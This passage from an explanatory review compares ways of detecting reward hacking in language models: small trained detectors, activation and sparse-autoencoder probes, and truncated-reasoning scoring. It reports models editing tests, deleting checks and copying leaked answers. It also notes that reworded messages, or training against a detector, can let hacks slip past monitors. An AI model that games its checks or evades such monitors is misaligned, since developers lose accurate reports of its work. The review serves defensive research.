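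Shortening a transcript carries a similar risk. Qwen 3.5 Flash kept an AUROC of 0.958 when it picked out suspicious excerpts and judged only those, but its AUROC fell to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano picked the excerpts for it.

### A much cheaper detector

Running a large language model over every response in a training run can be too expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a detector with only 14 million parameters on a laptop in 15 hours. Their data came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agent runs on command-line tasks with exploitable checks, and included 2,386 hacks, 2,376 runs in which the agent was prompted to hack but the benchmark recorded no hack, and 2,352 ordinary successes.

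The detector first uses a small transformer to turn each run into a point on a sphere. Each run has three yes-or-no labels: whether it earned the reward, whether it was a hack, and whether the prompt asked for a hack. Training moves each pair of points towards a target distance of 2/3 for each label on which the two runs differ. A hack and an ordinary success both earned the reward but differ on the other two labels, so their target distance is 4/3. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, then uses the points to estimate the probability of a hack.

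On 690 runs from tasks it had not seen, the detector had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83.0% of the hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The researchers also compared it with GPT-5.4 on 442 of these runs, excluding those in which the agent was told to hack but no hack was recorded. On this subset, the small detector had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.951 for GPT-5.4, and caught 90.6% of hacks at the same false-positive rate, compared with 71.3%. The researchers roughly estimate that the small detector costs about 10,000 times less per run.

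The comparison probably makes the small detector look better than it is. Every hacked run began with a prompt that asked for a hack, and a language model later rewrote the agent's messages in those runs to hide this. The descriptions of the clean runs do not mention any such rewriting. A detector trained on this data could therefore score well partly by recognising rewritten text. GPT-5.4 was not trained on the data, so it could not have learned to do this.

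The small detector depends heavily on the agent's messages. Without them, its AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621. A version trained from the start on commands and their output reached 0.763, but caught only 22.8% of hacks at 5% false positives. In the benchmark's own tests on hacked runs with the messages blanked out, language-model judges averaged an AUROC of 0.917 and caught 44.0% of hacks at the same false-positive rate. The commands therefore contain more evidence than the small detector used. Rewording the messages also hid some hacks from it. After Claude Haiku rewrote the messages from 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, the detector missed seven of them.

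The labels for unrewarded runs are also a problem. Belenky and colleagues count 1,212 of these runs as clean. Quan and colleagues exclude unrewarded runs in the same collection from their yes-or-no labels, because they think an agent may have tried to hack and failed. A detector trained to classify failed attempts as clean would miss behaviour that a developer wants to discourage.

### Reading internal activity

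As a language model writes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A detector that reads activations can flag reward hacking before the response is finished, and it doesn't rely on the model describing its reasoning honestly. But activations are hard to interpret because each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that makes activations easier to interpret. It learns to convert each list of activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the list from them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that detectors built on these features outperformed those built on raw activations when little computing power was available during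 use.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, applied this to reward hacking. They made two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. One version trained on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit a stated scoring rule. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 8,000 features on the last four layers. For each layer, a linear classifier then learned to tell the two versions apart. It compresses the features into a shorter list $f_t$ at token $t$ and calculates

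$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot f_t + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The detector averages these probabilities over all tokens and the four layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

To test the detector on models it had not seen, the researchers trained further versions on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. They compared its flags with GPT-4o's judgements using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flags that are right, with recall $R$, the share of hacks caught:

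$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The scores for the mixtures ranged from 0.760 to 0.946. In the Llama family, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in the Qwen family it rose towards the end. A detector that checked only the start or only the end would therefore work better for one family than the other.

All the hacking examples came from one benchmark, which limits what the result can show. The classifier was also trained to identify which version of the model produced each token, without labels for whether a response was a hack, so it could have learned differences in style between the two training datasets. GPT-4o's judgements partly guard against this, but a language model's labels are uncertain too.

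Jiang and colleagues used labels for individual responses instead. They collected 173,561 runs from Qwen3-8B, with prompts that permitted shortcuts, and labelled each run by whether it attempted one, successful or not. Deleting a failing test counted as an attempt even if another test still failed. GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the runs. A rule labelled the other 36,661 as clean because they had failed the visible tests and left the test files unchanged. One of their detectors averages only the eight highest token scores, which helps when a hack takes up little of the response. If 10 tokens out of 600 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average over all tokens is 0.11, but the average of the top eight is 0.9.

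The study's best detector combined activations with simple features of the finished code and tests. Its average AUROC was 0.997 when it compared honest and dishonest runs on the same problem, so it could not succeed just by learning which problems were easy to exploit. It added only 8 milliseconds of computing time. However, some of the shortcuts were easy to detect without activations. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of shortcuts involved changing them, which comparing the files before and after would reveal.

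### How early does the reasoning earn the reward?

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* starts from the idea that models hack when exploiting a loophole is easier than doing the task. A model solving a problem usually needs most of its reasoning to reach the answer. A model copying a leaked answer could earn the reward almost at once, even if it then writes a page of convincing mathematics.

The method cuts the model's reasoning off at several points, makes it answer immediately each time, and records the average proxy reward. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. In this invented example, the straight-line area is 0.28 for the honest response and 0.98 for the hack:

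| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Hack | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The detector flags a response that scores above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning. The method is called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) and is unrelated to the TRACE dataset of coding runs.

Researchers tested the detection method on models that had learned to exploit loopholes through reinforcement learning. In one mathematics task, the prompt leaked the answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and some models learned to solve the problem normally and then add a minus sign. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on leaked mathematics answers, the method had an F1 score close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning scored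 about 0.7. In programming, where the prompt contained a solution the model was told not to use, the method scored about 0.6 and the language model below 0.1.

The method can also help find a previously unknown loophole. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the leaked problem numbers. Sorting by the reasoning reader's verdicts did not reveal the leak.

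Reasoning effort is a poor guide to reward hacking when an honest answer also takes little reasoning. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer without reasoning, and a model that keeps writing after it has solved an easy problem will also get a high hacking score. The threshold for flagging hacking is too high if the original policy was already hacking. One small model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, so there was no reasoning to cut short for the test.

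The two kinds of detector complement each other, because loopholes that take work to exploit are harder for this method to detect but easier for a model that reads the output. When the leaked answer was a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model tended to write down the steps, so the 72-billion-parameter reader could catch the exploit.

### Do the results carry over to hacking learned in training?

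Most of the evidence so far comes from models that were prompted to hack. In Quan and colleagues' test, 4,268 of the 5,021 items (85%) come from datasets built this way. When a model is told to cheat, its output may describe the cheating openly, and such descriptions may be absent when a model discovers a loophole during reinforcement learning. High detection accuracy on prompted examples could therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on hacks learned in training.

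The objection is serious, but unprompted hacks are not always harder to spot. All the examples of reward tampering in the test came from one dataset, from *Countdown-Code*, which consists entirely of unprompted responses. The four stronger detectors with full coverage classified 98% to 100% of these correctly. The hacks were blatant, since the model had removed an essential check from the test file. How visible a hack is may matter more than whether it was prompted.

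Training a detector on examples can make it worse on unfamiliar ones. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of six datasets at a time and tested it on the one left out. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895 but lowered it on School of Reward Hacks from 0.869 to 0.729. Training on multiple-choice questions about hacking gave an AUROC of 0.999 on new questions of that kind but 0.492, no better than chance, on written responses. A developer should therefore test a detector on data from a source not used in its training.

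Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors on runs whose prompts did not permit shortcuts, and the AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 1.00. This makes it less likely that the detectors had only learned to recognise permission to cheat, but it does not show whether they would recognise hacking that a policy had learned through training.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the most direct test. The researchers started with GPT-OSS-20B, which hacked in only five of 1,995 responses to programming problems. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning in an environment with three known loopholes, a rule-based check flagged 970 responses to the same prompts. To build a detector, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write about 1,000 examples in which a model used an exploit, considered one and rejected it, or solved the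 problem without mentioning exploits. They ran the original model on these texts and trained the detector on its activations, without using any responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

Without further changes, the detector distinguished hacking tokens from other tokens in the trained model's own responses with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged every hacked response among the 553 tested and raised 14 false alarms. In ten of the false alarms, a language-model judge had also marked passages related to hacking. In one of these, the model chose an exploit in its reasoning, but the response ended before it gave any code.

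This is good evidence that a detector built from written examples can recognise hacking that appears later in training, but the conditions were favourable. The prompt described all three exploits and told the model not to use them, and the written examples covered the same three. Detecting a loophole that nobody anticipated would be a much harder test. The people who designed the instructions for writing the examples had also already read some of the trained model's responses. In addition, the token-level figure excludes passages in which the model only considered hacking.

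A policy trained against a detector can learn to avoid detection instead of learning to stop hacking. Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on their detector's score from the reward in GRPO. Strong penalties reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the detector was still accurate as the policy changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu lowered the reward for flagged responses, which kept hacking near zero for 720 steps in all three repeats.

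Whether a detector still works after a model is trained against it seems to depend on how the penalty is applied. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried adjusting the model's parameters directly to lower the detector's score. By step 720, the original detector no longer flagged known hacks when the researchers ran them through the trained model. When they lowered the reward instead, the detector still caught nearly all of them. A developer who trains against a detector can check for this failure by running the same labelled hacks through each new checkpoint.
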